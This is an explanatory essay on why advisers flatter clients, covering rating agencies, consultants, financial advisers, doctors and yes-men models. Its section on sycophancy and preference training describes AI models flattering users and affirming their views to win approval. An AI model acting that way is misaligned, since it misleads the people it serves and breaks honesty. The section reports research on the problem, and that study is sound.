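# Flattering advice: when the payer bears the harm and when outsiders do

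## What is the difference between flattery that harms the payer and flattery that harms others?

An adviser flatters a client by giving a judgement more favourable than the evidence warrants, because the client wants to hear it. Consultants, financial advisers, auditors and credit rating agencies all depend on somebody's approval for their next fee, so they have a reason to flatter. People who use AI assistants now face a similar problem, since developers train those assistants partly on human approval. Who bears the harm and which remedies can work both depend heavily on the kind of advice.

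Suppose a chief executive badly wants to buy a rival company and hires a consultant to assess the deal. The consultant can see from the accounts that the price is far too high, but she writes that the purchase is bold and sensible. The company buys the rival, which loses money for years, and the company that paid for the report bears the losses.

Now suppose a company wants to borrow by selling a bond, which is a loan cut into pieces that investors can buy and trade. The company pays a credit rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay. The agency grades the bond as safer than the evidence supports, so investors accept a lower interest rate and the company saves money every year. If the company later fails to repay, the investors bear the loss, though they had no say in choosing the agency.

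The company that hired the consultant would have been better off with an honest adviser, but the borrower would have been worse off with an honest agency and so had a reason to prefer a flattering one.

### Four roles

The person who pays for advice may not be the one who judges it, acts on it, or bears the loss if it is wrong. In the consultant's case, one company does all four. In the bond case, the borrower pays for the rating and judges it, while investors act on it and bear most of the loss.

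The payer is the person or firm whose money or business the adviser needs to keep. Judging advice here means forming the opinion that decides whether the adviser gets its next job. An outsider is anyone who bears a loss from the advice but neither bought it nor judged it. The bond investors are outsiders even though they read the rating, relied on it and had opinions about it, because the borrower's opinion decides whether the agency is hired again.

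The arrangement in the bond example is the normal one. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), describes "issuer-pay" as the main business model of the rating agencies it oversees, and warns that an agency may rate too high to keep the borrower as a client. Standard & Poor's has admitted to something close to this. The US Department of Justice's 2015 press release, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, sets out what S&P acknowledged about its ratings between 2004 and 2007. The products were bundles of mortgages and other debts, not ordinary company bonds, and the clients were the investment banks that issued them. S&P's executives decided when to test and introduce updates to one of its rating models partly based on how the updates would affect business with those issuers. In 2007 the relevant people at S&P knew that many of the underlying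 home loans were delinquent and that losses were probable, but S&P kept issuing and confirming positive ratings. The Attorney General, Eric Holder, said this may have spared S&P's clients disappointment while doing major harm to the wider economy.

### An illustration with numbers

The simple arithmetic below illustrates the difference. It is not a published model and is much cruder than the formal models economists have built of the ratings market.

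Let *b* be the payer's benefit from the favourable verdict, such as a cheaper loan or the satisfaction of seeing a cherished deal go ahead. Let *h* be the payer's own share of the harm. Let *q* be the chance that the payer sees the harm and traces it to the advice. The payer keeps a flattering adviser when

*b* > *q* × *h*

A company that overpays for a rival on a consultant's advice loses the same amount whatever the value of *q*. A low *q* means only that the loss carries little weight when the company decides whether to hire the consultant again, as when the board blames fuel prices for the loss and keeps the consultant.

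Take *b* = 10 and a total harm of 100, and vary the rest.

| Payer's share of the harm (*h*) | Outsiders' share | Chance of tracing it (*q*) | *q* × *h* | Does the payer keep the flatterer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | No |
| 30 | 70 | 0.2 | 6 | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| 5 | 95 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

When the payer bears all 100 of the harm, flattery survives only if the payer is unlikely to spot the damage. The break-even point is *q* = 0.1, so the adviser won't survive if the payer's chance of spotting it rises above one in ten. When the payer bears only 5, flattery survives even at *q* = 1, because a fully informed payer still gains 10 and loses 5. Everyone taken together is 90 worse off, but the remaining 95 of harm falls on outsiders and doesn't affect the payer's decision, however large it is.

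So better information for the payer can cure flattery that harms the payer, but not flattery whose harm falls mostly on others. The dividing line is where *h* equals *b*. When *h* is less than *b*, no amount of information is enough, because *q* cannot rise above 1. A remedy then has to change the payer's share of the loss, the benefit the payer gets from a good verdict, or who chooses the adviser.

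Outsiders can also learn that advice is flattering. If investors knew that a particular rating was inflated, they would demand the higher interest rate anyway, and *b* would shrink towards zero. This would help by making the flattery worthless to the borrower, but it requires investors to work out for themselves which bonds are riskier than their ratings suggest, and they were relying on the agency to do that.

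The arithmetic also leaves out conscience. Some advisers tell the truth even when it hurts them, and some payers would rather not profit from a stranger's loss, so flattery is rarer than the inequality alone would suggest.

### Credence goods and externalities

Economists have long had names for the two conditions that let flattery survive in the table, a low *q* and a small *h*.

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot easily judge even after using it. A shopper can inspect a shirt before buying it, and a diner can judge a restaurant after the meal. But a motorist whose car runs again after an expensive repair still does not know whether a cheaper one would have worked. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to an earlier classification of goods, with repair services as a typical example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer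 (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, add taxi rides in a strange city and medical treatment. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is what one would expect if surgeons were more careful with patients who can judge whether they need an operation, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in health.

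Mechanics and surgeons who cheat usually do it with bad news, by inventing a fault or exaggerating an illness, while a flattering consultant does it with good news. In each case the client cannot check what the expert says and bears the loss. The safeguards that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe therefore protect the customer: a warranty, a published list of standard repair times, or the old advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot.

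Some kinds of information do not raise *q*, however. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran experimental markets in which experts diagnosed and treated consumers' problems for money. Among human experts and human consumers, a rule that obliged experts to solve the problem made the market more efficient, but a rule that let consumers verify which treatment they had received did not. This is probably because consumers who know which treatment they received still do not know which one they needed. Similarly, a board can read a consultant's full report and still be unable to tell whether a better adviser would have said no.

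An externality is harm that a transaction does to people who took no part in it. For example, a factory that pollutes a river can sell its goods for less, but people downstream get dirty water. Similarly, when a borrower buys an inflated rating, the purchase harms investors. Economists' standard answer to pollution is a tax equal to the damage done to others. In the illustration, this would be a charge of 95 on the payer, which would raise *h* from 5 to 100. Information would then matter again, because a penalty deters only if somebody can trace the damage back to the rating.

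### Sycophancy and preference training

Sycophancy is flattery or undue agreement by an AI model towards its user. The obvious form is agreement with a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe a less obvious form, in which the model affirms the user's conduct or self-image. For example, when a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the model may disagree and tell them what they hoped to hear, that the decision was right for them.

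Researchers measure flattery in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that earlier studies had variously counted agreement with factual errors, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they framed a problem. Its own experiments compare a neutral AI with one instructed to affirm users' views, whether or not the views deserve it. Agreement is correct when the user is right, so results about agreement are not necessarily results about flattery.

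Much of the concern about sycophancy comes from how developers train assistants. In preference training, also called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), labellers compare or score a model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Labellers can be hired workers or ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. Usually the developer also trains a separate reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, and uses its scores to train the assistant. This process can produce flattery even if nobody intends it. Labellers only have to like flattering replies slightly better than candid ones, often enough for the difference to show up in the scores.

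There is some evidence that people prefer chatbots that take their side. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than the others did, and were more willing to use it again. Nobody trained a model on those ratings, so it is an inference, though a small one, that training on such ratings would encourage flattery.

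An assistant's advice is often a credence good as well. Erlei points out that when people rely on an AI model as their main source of expert knowledge, they cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. In the illustration's terms, the user's *q* is low. The user's share of the harm is harder to determine, because a quarrel involves another person.

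### Most markets mix the two

Outside invented examples, the harm rarely falls only on the payer or only on outsiders. The case of Swissair, the Swiss national airline that collapsed in October 2001, resembles the consultant's story, but the losses spread well beyond the client. Buerkle and Smith (2002), in *Who lost Swissair*, report that a 1998 paper by the consultancy McKinsey recommended a "hunter" strategy of buying stakes in other airlines. Over the next two years Swissair bought 49 per cent of a German charter carrier and of three French regional airlines, among others, and for 2000 it reported a net loss of 2.89 billion francs. The federal government put in 1.45 billion francs to keep the planes flying, so Swiss taxpayers paid for a strategy they had no say in. Hamilton and Micklethwait (2006), in *Swissair*, count over-reliance on external consultants among the lessons. None of this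 shows that McKinsey was flattering anyone, since its consultants may have believed their advice, and Swissair had already bought nearly half of the Belgian airline Sabena in 1995.

Another episode from the same collapse is closer to the bond example. In July 2000 Christopher Chandiramani, an equity analyst at Credit Suisse, wrote in a market commentary that Swissair would need to write down some of its acquisitions. The bank fired him a few days later, saying he had broken its rules by talking to the press. Credit Suisse was Swissair's main bank, and its chief executive sat on Swissair's board. Investors stood to gain from candid commentary, but Credit Suisse did not need to please them to keep Swissair's banking business.

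The payer may not be one party even inside a single firm, and most firms are more divided in this way than the one in the opening example. In a 2020 letter to his shareholders, reported in the Associated Press' *Buffett says Wall Street advice usually favors more deals*, Warren Buffett compared asking Wall Street about a deal to asking "the barber whether you need a haircut". He wrote that advisers almost always favour the deal the chief executive has proposed, and that this works very well for both of them, whatever its shortcomings for shareholders. The company pays the fee, but the chief executive often picks the adviser and benefits from running a larger business, while the shareholders bear most of the loss, so *h* may be quite small for the person who makes the choice.

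Flattering private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and a limited set of investors, can also harm both the payer and outsiders. The SEC notes that a client may want such a rating to determine how much capital regulators require it to hold, and would then benefit from a higher grade. An insurer that buys a flattering rating on a bond it owns can hold less capital, but it still loses money if the borrower defaults. If it has too little capital to absorb the loss, its policyholders bear the rest of the harm, and they will probably never have seen the rating.

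## Why do clients keep paying for flattery that costs them?

A company that loses money on a flattering report can hire a different consultant next time and tell other companies, whose business the consultant also needs, what happened. It could also have bought a second opinion before it signed the deal. If repeat business, reputation and second opinions all worked well, flatterers would slowly lose their clients.

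Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that markets punish flattery. Firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, he wrote, so the lasting problem is in government, where market feedback is weak or absent. But bankruptcy hurts the firm that listened to the flattery. An outside adviser stays in business unless his next clients connect him with the loss, which is often hard.

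### Late and noisy results

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) studied the records of nearly 500,000 clients of two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. The firms' advisers recommended mutual funds, which pool many savers' money and invest it. After fees, the clients earned about 3 per cent a year less than they would have by passively holding the market at similar risk. Over 30 years, that gap would leave savings at less than half the size they would otherwise have reached.

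A single client could hardly have seen this shortfall of about 3 percentage points a year in his own returns. The average client's portfolio also swung by about 7 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to the market as a whole. The effect of luck on average returns shrinks only with the square root of time, so on a rough calculation the client would need (2 × 7 ÷ 3)², or about 22 years of returns, to be fairly sure that he was not just unlucky. Choosing between advisers is even harder. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by the returns on the advisers' own portfolios. Clients of the top tenth earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of the bottom tenth, and by the same calculation a client would need more than 75 years to detect that gap.

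Fees accounted for most of the shortfall, and anyone can look them up on the first day. Clients still didn't move towards the better advisers. Advisers who held expensive, poorly diversified portfolios themselves had, if anything, more clients. Financial knowledge didn't help much either. Clients whose knowledge was listed as moderate or high on the firms' forms paid higher fees than those with low knowledge.

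### Why an honest boss gets yes-men

A client who can't judge advice by its results may have only their own opinion to go on when deciding whether to pay for more. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how judging work this way can lead workers to conform to their supervisors' opinions even though the firm wants honest work. The model is about employees, but a consultant hoping for another contract is in much the same position.

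*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic case. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the profit from a new factory. An employee can study the question, and his estimate becomes more accurate the harder he works. The boss wants to reward hard work, and she has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the true figure, she has to base his pay on how close his report comes to her estimate.

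This works well as long as the employee has no idea what she thinks. They are both estimating the same number, so his best guess at her figure is his own honest finding, and a more careful study brings him closer to her figure on average. But if he can learn something about her opinion, he has an incentive to shade his report towards what he thinks she believes, and to spend time finding out what that is instead of studying the factory.

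Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that the employee's study points to a profit of 100 million, and office gossip suggests that the boss expects 140 million. All the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and neither person had any idea of the profit beforehand. Let *s* be the variance of the error in the study, *u* the variance of the error in the boss's estimate, and *g* the variance of the error in the gossip about her estimate. An employee who wanted only to get the profit right would give the gossip a weight of

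*s* ÷ (*s* + *u* + *g*)

and an employee who wanted only to match the boss would give it a weight of

(*s* + *u*) ÷ (*s* + *u* + *g*)

The second weight is always larger, because gossip about the boss is a better clue to her opinion than to the profit. The results for *s* = 100 and *u* = 400 are as follows.

| What the employee knows of the boss's view | Honest estimate (millions) | Report that pays best (millions) |
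|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Gossip that she expects 140 (*g* = 500) | 104 | 120 |
| Her exact figure, 140 (*g* = 0) | 108 | 140 |

The honest estimate also rightly moves a little towards 140, because the boss's opinion is some evidence about the factory, so only the difference between the two columns is flattery.

The boss can't fully correct for the shading, even if she knows about it. She doesn't know what gossip reached the employee, so working backwards from his report of 120 leaves her with the gossip's errors as well as the study's. The figure she recovers has an error variance of 600, which is worse than the 400 of her own rough estimate and the 100 of the study. When the employee knows her exact estimate, his report contains only her own opinion.

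Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up this kind of incentive pay, to keep its workers honest. In response, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) showed that under an optimally designed contract the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. So a boss's ignorance doesn't have to produce yes-men. But most clients don't offer their advisers such a contract. They offer the prospect of more work, which depends partly on whether the last report seemed sensible to them.

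A second opinion has the same weakness if the second adviser also knows what the client thinks. Competition may even make this worse. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled a contest in which employees gather private information for an investment decision and the firm rewards them by rank. They found that such a contest can make employees agree too much with preconceived ideas, and that paying each employee under a separate contract reduces the problem. A client who interviews two consultants and hires the one who makes more sense to him is running a similar contest.

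Advisers may also slant their advice when nobody rewards agreement and they want nearly the same things as the client. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and shares the client's preferences, except that he ignores the value to her of choosing none. Because the client may reject every project, he leans towards one that will look good to her, even when both would be better off with another.

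### Advisers who share the mistake

In all of these models, the adviser knows better than he says. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested whether real financial advisers correct their clients' errors. They trained people to pose as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected return chasing, or buying whatever has recently gone up, which suits advisers' financial interests. Others held a lot of one company's shares, or index funds, which follow the market at low cost and earn advisers little. The advisers failed to correct their visitors' errors and often reinforced those that made them money. They encouraged return chasing and pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments for a higher fee, even on visitors who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

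Only part of this is flattery. An adviser who mainly wanted to please would have told the visitor with the index funds that she had chosen well. These advisers supported clients' bad ideas and argued against good ones when doing so paid them, so fees seem to have mattered more to them than agreeing with the client. For visitors who were chasing returns, the advice that flattered them also happened to earn the advisers more.

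The Canadian records, which also show what advisers did with their own money, suggest that the advisers did not know they were giving bad advice. Of the 4,407 advisers in Linnainmaa and colleagues' data, 3,276 had a personal portfolio at their firm.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share invested in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average past-year ranking of funds bought (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
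| Average annual fund fee | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Annual turnover in ordinary (non-retirement) accounts | 34% | 52% |

The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, usually to a slightly greater degree. They too lagged the market by about 3 per cent a year after fees, even counting the commissions they earned on their own purchases. They would have gained about 0.75 percentage points a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

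Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 advisers who left the business, most of whom kept their portfolios at the old firm. With no clients left to persuade, they still chased returns and bought actively managed funds, and their funds were as expensive as before relative to others of the same type. This suggests that advisers don't buy bad funds just to persuade clients that they believe in them.

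The advisers were passing on their own beliefs, not just attracting clients who already had these tastes. The researchers tested this by looking at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or left. Before the change, about 1 per cent of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by the future adviser. Afterwards the overlap rose more than fourfold.

This is good evidence that many advisers were sincere, though it comes from two firms in one country, and one of the researchers disclosed funding from Canadian financial firms. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest among other advisers. As a contrast, they cite Levitt and Syverson's finding that estate agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more, which suggests that those agents knew better than they advised.

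However, an adviser's sincerity doesn't protect the client. The Canadian advisers were more like franchisees than employees, and they stayed in business only if they attracted and kept enough clients. Suppose savers like to hear that a clever choice of funds will beat the market. Advisers who honestly believe this will then attract more clients than advisers who don't, and clients will hear what they hoped to hear although nobody is flattering them. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't measure what clients wanted to hear. If it is right, clients' preferences can favour mistaken advisers even when every adviser is honest. Banning commissions would do little about this. A second opinion would rarely help either, because index funds made up only about 1.5 per cent of the Canadian market and most other advisers probably held the same beliefs.

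### Clients who enjoy agreement

Some clients value agreement itself. Chatbot users seem to like having their side taken, and a chief executive may find it reassuring to hear that his takeover is wise. Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, modelled people who care about how the future looks to them and can choose how to interpret bad news. In his model, denial is contagious when it harms others. If a colleague's optimism is leading the firm towards disaster, the truth becomes more painful to face, so people are more tempted to ignore it, and a flattering adviser makes that easier.

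Medicine seems a good place to see whether pleased clients come to harm. American health plans survey patients about their doctors and use the results to help set doctors' pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or other clinician in the previous year. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter on spending and hospital use the following year. It also tracked deaths among 36,428 of the patients over an average of 3.9 years. The study adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

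The most satisfied patients had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission and somewhat lower odds of an emergency visit. Their care cost 8.8 per cent more in total, and their prescription drugs 9.1 per cent more. They were also 26 per cent more likely to die during the follow-up, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 53 per cent. Fenton and colleagues suggested, as one possible explanation, that patients often ask for tests and treatments of little or no benefit, doctors often agree, and the extra care carries risks.

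Four of the study's five satisfaction questions asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. The fifth asked for an overall rating of care. The study didn't measure flattery or whether doctors agreed to patients' requests, and a doctor could score well on all five questions while giving very unwelcome news.

Sicker patients may also get more attention from their doctors and so be more satisfied, and they are more likely to die anyway. Fenton and colleagues countered that their most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and that the difference in mortality grew to 44 per cent when they left out patients who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. But self-reported health is weak evidence, because people who rate their doctor generously may also rate their own health generously.

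According to lecture slides from UCLA, the effect is also implausibly large, as it would make a good experience with a doctor more dangerous than a major chronic condition. The slides say that better care could have prevented only 21 per cent of the deaths. Deaths of that kind would have had to more than double to account for the whole increase. This objection makes a purely causal reading hard to believe, though it is less decisive than it looks, since needless treatment could kill people whom better care for their original illness would not have saved. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reviewed the wider literature and found roughly the opposite pattern, with better patient experiences tending to go with better clinical outcomes and less use of health care.

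A later study avoids the main weakness in Fenton's design, which is that the satisfaction scores and the outcomes came from the same patients. In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, to measure how much needless care the patients of 100,743 primary care practitioners received. This included prostate cancer tests for men over 75 and early scans for ordinary back pain. The ratings came from a separate survey that included very few of the same patients. Practitioners whose patients received the most needless care did not get better ratings, as they should have if patients reward doctors for needless tests. When the researchers split the practitioners into ten groups by the amount of needless care, the average ratings of overall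 care and of the personal doctor differed by less than 0.06 points on a ten-point scale.

Fenton's result is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients leads to more deaths, and Sanghavi's is fairly strong evidence that needless tests don't improve ratings. But doctors may believe they do. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order things like advanced scans for acute back pain. An adviser who expects clients to punish candour may flatter them even if they wouldn't have minded the truth.

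### The manager who hires and the firm that pays

When a company hires a consultant, a manager usually chooses the adviser while the shareholders bear most of the loss from bad advice, as with the takeovers in Warren Buffett's letter. The manager may want support for a decision she has already made. If she wants to build a factory abroad, for example, a favourable report helps her to persuade the board, and if the factory fails, she can say that she took outside advice. She may also have moved to another job by then. Because she has so little at stake, better information about the consultant's record won't change her choice. Consulting can therefore harm outsiders, in this case the shareholders, even though it looks like a market in which only the payer bears the harm. To fix this, the board or somebody else who answers to the shareholders would have to choose the consultant.

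This split may also explain why bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions quite clear, as a post on Overcoming Bias points out. In Prendergast's model they should hide their opinions, because a boss who reveals hers too early ruins the report. One explanation in the post is that these bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Such a manager can use agreement whether or not it is accurate, and a consultant can supply it as well as an employee can. The post offers no data for this, and it also suggests that bosses may simply be displaying dominance.

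### When clients do punish flattery

Suppose a homeowner asks a roofer whether her roof will last the winter. He says it will, but in December water comes through the bedroom ceiling. She probably won't hire him again. The leak came quickly and had one obvious cause, she paid for the damage herself, and the pleasure of hearing good news in October was worth much less than a dry bedroom. When clients buy investment advice or a takeover report, at least one of these conditions is usually missing.

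Clients may keep paying even when they notice a fault. Lateness was one answer in Sanghavi's survey that did vary a good deal between practitioners. Patients in the group with the most needless care reported more late appointments than those in the group with the least, by about 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. Patients can easily tell when a doctor is running late, yet their overall ratings of the doctor barely differed between the groups, so they didn't punish the lateness much.

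When results come too late to help, clients need some standard other than their own opinion for judging advice. Prendergast's model implies that one easy precaution is for clients to withhold their views until the report is finished. A second opinion is also more useful from someone who hasn't heard the client's view or the first adviser's answer, and who has no chance of winning the work that follows.

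To stop paying for flattery, clients also need a more candid adviser to switch to. Antoinette Schoar, an economist who co-wrote the study of visits to financial advisers, has warned that honest advisers may struggle to compete when many customers know little about finance, because less scrupulous rivals can attract those customers with exaggerated claims. Candour can also take more time. Fenton and colleagues note that a doctor can refuse a patient's request and still satisfy the patient by addressing the worry behind it, but that this requires a longer visit.

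## Why does flattery win customers when outsiders bear the harm?

Borrowers gain from inflated ratings, so they have no reason to punish a rating agency for flattery. The agency is restrained by the risk that investors will stop believing its ratings, which would make them worthless to borrowers. Economists have modelled how far an agency can flatter borrowers without losing the trust of too many investors.

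### The credit ratings game

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes a market with an issuer (the borrower), a rating agency and many investors. The issuer is selling an investment that is either good and never defaults, or bad and sometimes defaults. At the start everyone, including the issuer, thinks the two are equally likely. The agency can study the investment and reach a finding that is usually right. The game then runs as follows.

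1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It studies the investment and shows the issuer the rating it proposes, good or bad.
3. The issuer decides whether to buy the rating. If it does, the agency publishes the rating and collects the fee. If not, the rating stays private and the agency earns nothing. The issuer then sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the price and any published rating, and decide how much to buy.
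5. The investment pays out or defaults.

An issuer never pays for a bad rating, since publishing it would only lower the price of its security, so the agency earns money only when it proposes a good one. The market worked much like this before the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies typically collected their fee only if they issued the rating, and Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

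The model has two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors can't see whether the investment is good, but they understand what the agency and the issuer stand to gain, so they know when a good rating is uninformative. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, though not necessarily out of foolishness. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on the fund's returns has little reason to check a rating, and some regulations require managers to buy only highly rated investments.

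The agency in the model also has a reputation to lose. If an investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency had privately judged it to be bad. They ignore the agency's ratings from then on if it lied, but don't punish an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call the assumption that investors can tell the difference "somewhat extreme", because in practice this is hard even after a default. The threat to a real agency's reputation is therefore probably weaker than in the model.

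### When inflating a rating pays

Suppose the agency has found that an investment is probably bad. If it proposes a good rating anyway, it earns the fee but risks its future profits. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) show that the agency inflates the rating when

fee > *e* × *p* × *F*

where *e* is the chance that the agency's finding is correct, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *F* is the value of the agency's future profits. The right-hand side is the loss that the agency should expect from lying.

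The fee cannot exceed what the rating is worth to the issuer, which depends on how many investors are trusting. In an invented example, there are 100 investors, and each unit of the investment pays 100 if it doesn't default and nothing if it does. A bad investment defaults half the time, and the agency's findings are right 90 per cent of the time. Without a rating, investors put the chance of default at 25 per cent, so each buys one unit at 75 and the issuer collects 7,500. After a good rating, trusting investors put the chance of default at 5 per cent, and each buys two units at 95. Sophisticated investors know that this agency would call anything good, so they buy nothing at that price.

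If 60 of the 100 investors are trusting, the issuer collects 60 × 190, or 11,400. That is 3,900 more than it would get without a rating, so it would pay at most 3,900 for an inflated one. The agency's chance of being found out is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If its future profits are worth 10,000, it should expect to lose 4,500 by lying. That is more than the issuer would pay, so the agency stays honest, though small changes in these numbers would reverse the result.

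| Trusting investors (of 100) | Chance that a bad investment defaults | Agency's future profits | Most the issuer would pay for an inflated rating | Agency's expected loss from lying | Does the agency inflate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 3,900 | 4,500 | No |
| 70 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 4,500 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 3,900 | 3,600 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 3,140 | 2,700 | Yes |

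If there were fewer than 40 trusting investors and the chance of default were 0.5, an inflated rating would be worth nothing to the issuer, so the agency couldn't sell one even if it had no reputation to lose. Investors can therefore protect themselves from flattery they didn't pay for, but only if enough of them see through it.

An honest agency also has to limit its fee. In the top row of the table, it can't charge more than 4,500, because sophisticated investors would realise that a higher fee would give it a reason to lie.

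Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms, when several of these changes happen together. Investors have less incentive to check what they buy, so more of them are trusting. Bad investments also default less often, so a lying agency is less likely to be caught. Towards the end of a boom, the agency also has less future business to protect. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, which found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. This is only moderate support, because Bolton and colleagues had described an earlier draft as finding no overall systematic decline in rating standards.

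Issuers of mortgage-backed securities could also redesign a product that was about to get a bad rating. For example, an issuer could split a bundle of loans into a senior piece, which gets paid first, and a junior piece, which absorbs the early losses. It could then make the senior piece just safe enough for a good rating and keep the junior piece. In the model, this redesign serves only to attract trusting investors, who then pay too much, and it leaves people worse off overall even if the agency is honest.

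### Why a second agency can make things worse

A rival usually helps customers who dislike what a firm sells. Bizzotto, who has also modelled the ratings market, notes that regulators in the United States and the European Union argued for more competition among rating agencies, but Bolton and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

Part of the reason is that issuers can shop around for ratings even when every agency is honest. In the example above, a bad investment has a 10 per cent chance of getting a good rating from one honest agency by mistake. With two honest agencies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19 per cent. The issuer publishes the good rating and withholds the bad one. Sophisticated investors notice that a rating is missing, but trusting investors don't. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a fairly large share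 of trusting investors, two honest agencies always produce a less efficient market than one. Two agencies that inflate ratings are no better than one that does, and both cases are worse than having no agencies.

Competition could still help by making agencies more honest. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so each agency can charge less for an inflated rating and gains less by lying. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies are better than a single dishonest one. But an agency with a rival also has less future profit to lose. When Bolton and colleagues extend their model to two periods, so that reputation is worth what the agency can earn later, competition reduces the gain from lying and the value of reputation in the same proportion. The agencies are then no more honest than a monopolist would be, and the extra shopping for ratings makes the market worse.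 Lo (2012) reaches a more pessimistic result in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, where competition reduces the value of a good reputation but not the short-term gain from lying.

Efficiency here means the total gain to issuers, agencies and investors, however they divide it. A single honest agency might keep much of that gain through high fees, so issuers could reasonably prefer two agencies.

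According to Bolton and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share. The model predicts this, but Fitch may have grown for reasons that also affected ratings, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that competition caused the change.

If agencies inflate ratings because issuers pay only for good ones, one remedy is to make issuers pay in advance. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement of this kind with the three large agencies. In the model, advance payment removes the agency's reason to inflate, but the issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to publish every rating that an issuer pays for. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may not study the investment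 carefully, so they think somebody should also oversee the agencies' methods.

### A reputation for honesty and a reputation for leniency

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest. Standard & Poor's told the SEC in 2002 that its ratings business depended wholly on the market's confidence in its credibility. The argument is reasonable, and it holds in the top row of the table, where the agency turns down a profitable lie because it has more to lose later.

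Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet modelled a single agency that builds its reputation over time. According to Bolton and colleagues, the model shows that the agency has less reason to tell the truth when it does more business in complex products. Concern for reputation should therefore be most likely to keep an agency honest when most of its income comes from simpler ratings. The model can also produce cycles, in which an agency rates accurately until investors trust it and then collects fees for inflated ratings. A good record can therefore be a reason to worry, because investors' trust makes inflated ratings more profitable.

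The timing of the mortgage crisis fits this account quite well. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as the market for complex products grew, and the conduct that S&P later acknowledged dates from 2004 to 2007. But much else changed in those years, including house prices, and the agencies' statistical models were based on little historical data.

These models consider a rating agency's reputation with investors. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) adds issuers as a second audience. An agency wants investors to think it credible, but it may also want issuers to think it lenient. Frenkel shows that in a market with few issuers, an agency may inflate ratings to build this "double reputation".

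An agency could have both reputations at once. If a bank knows that its latest bundle of loans is poor and the agency gives the bundle a top rating, the bank learns immediately that the agency is lenient. Investors see only the rating and learn nothing more unless the loans go bad, perhaps years later. In the meantime, the bank brings its next ten deals to the same agency. If the agency instead served thousands of occasional issuers, a favour to one of them would earn it little repeat business.

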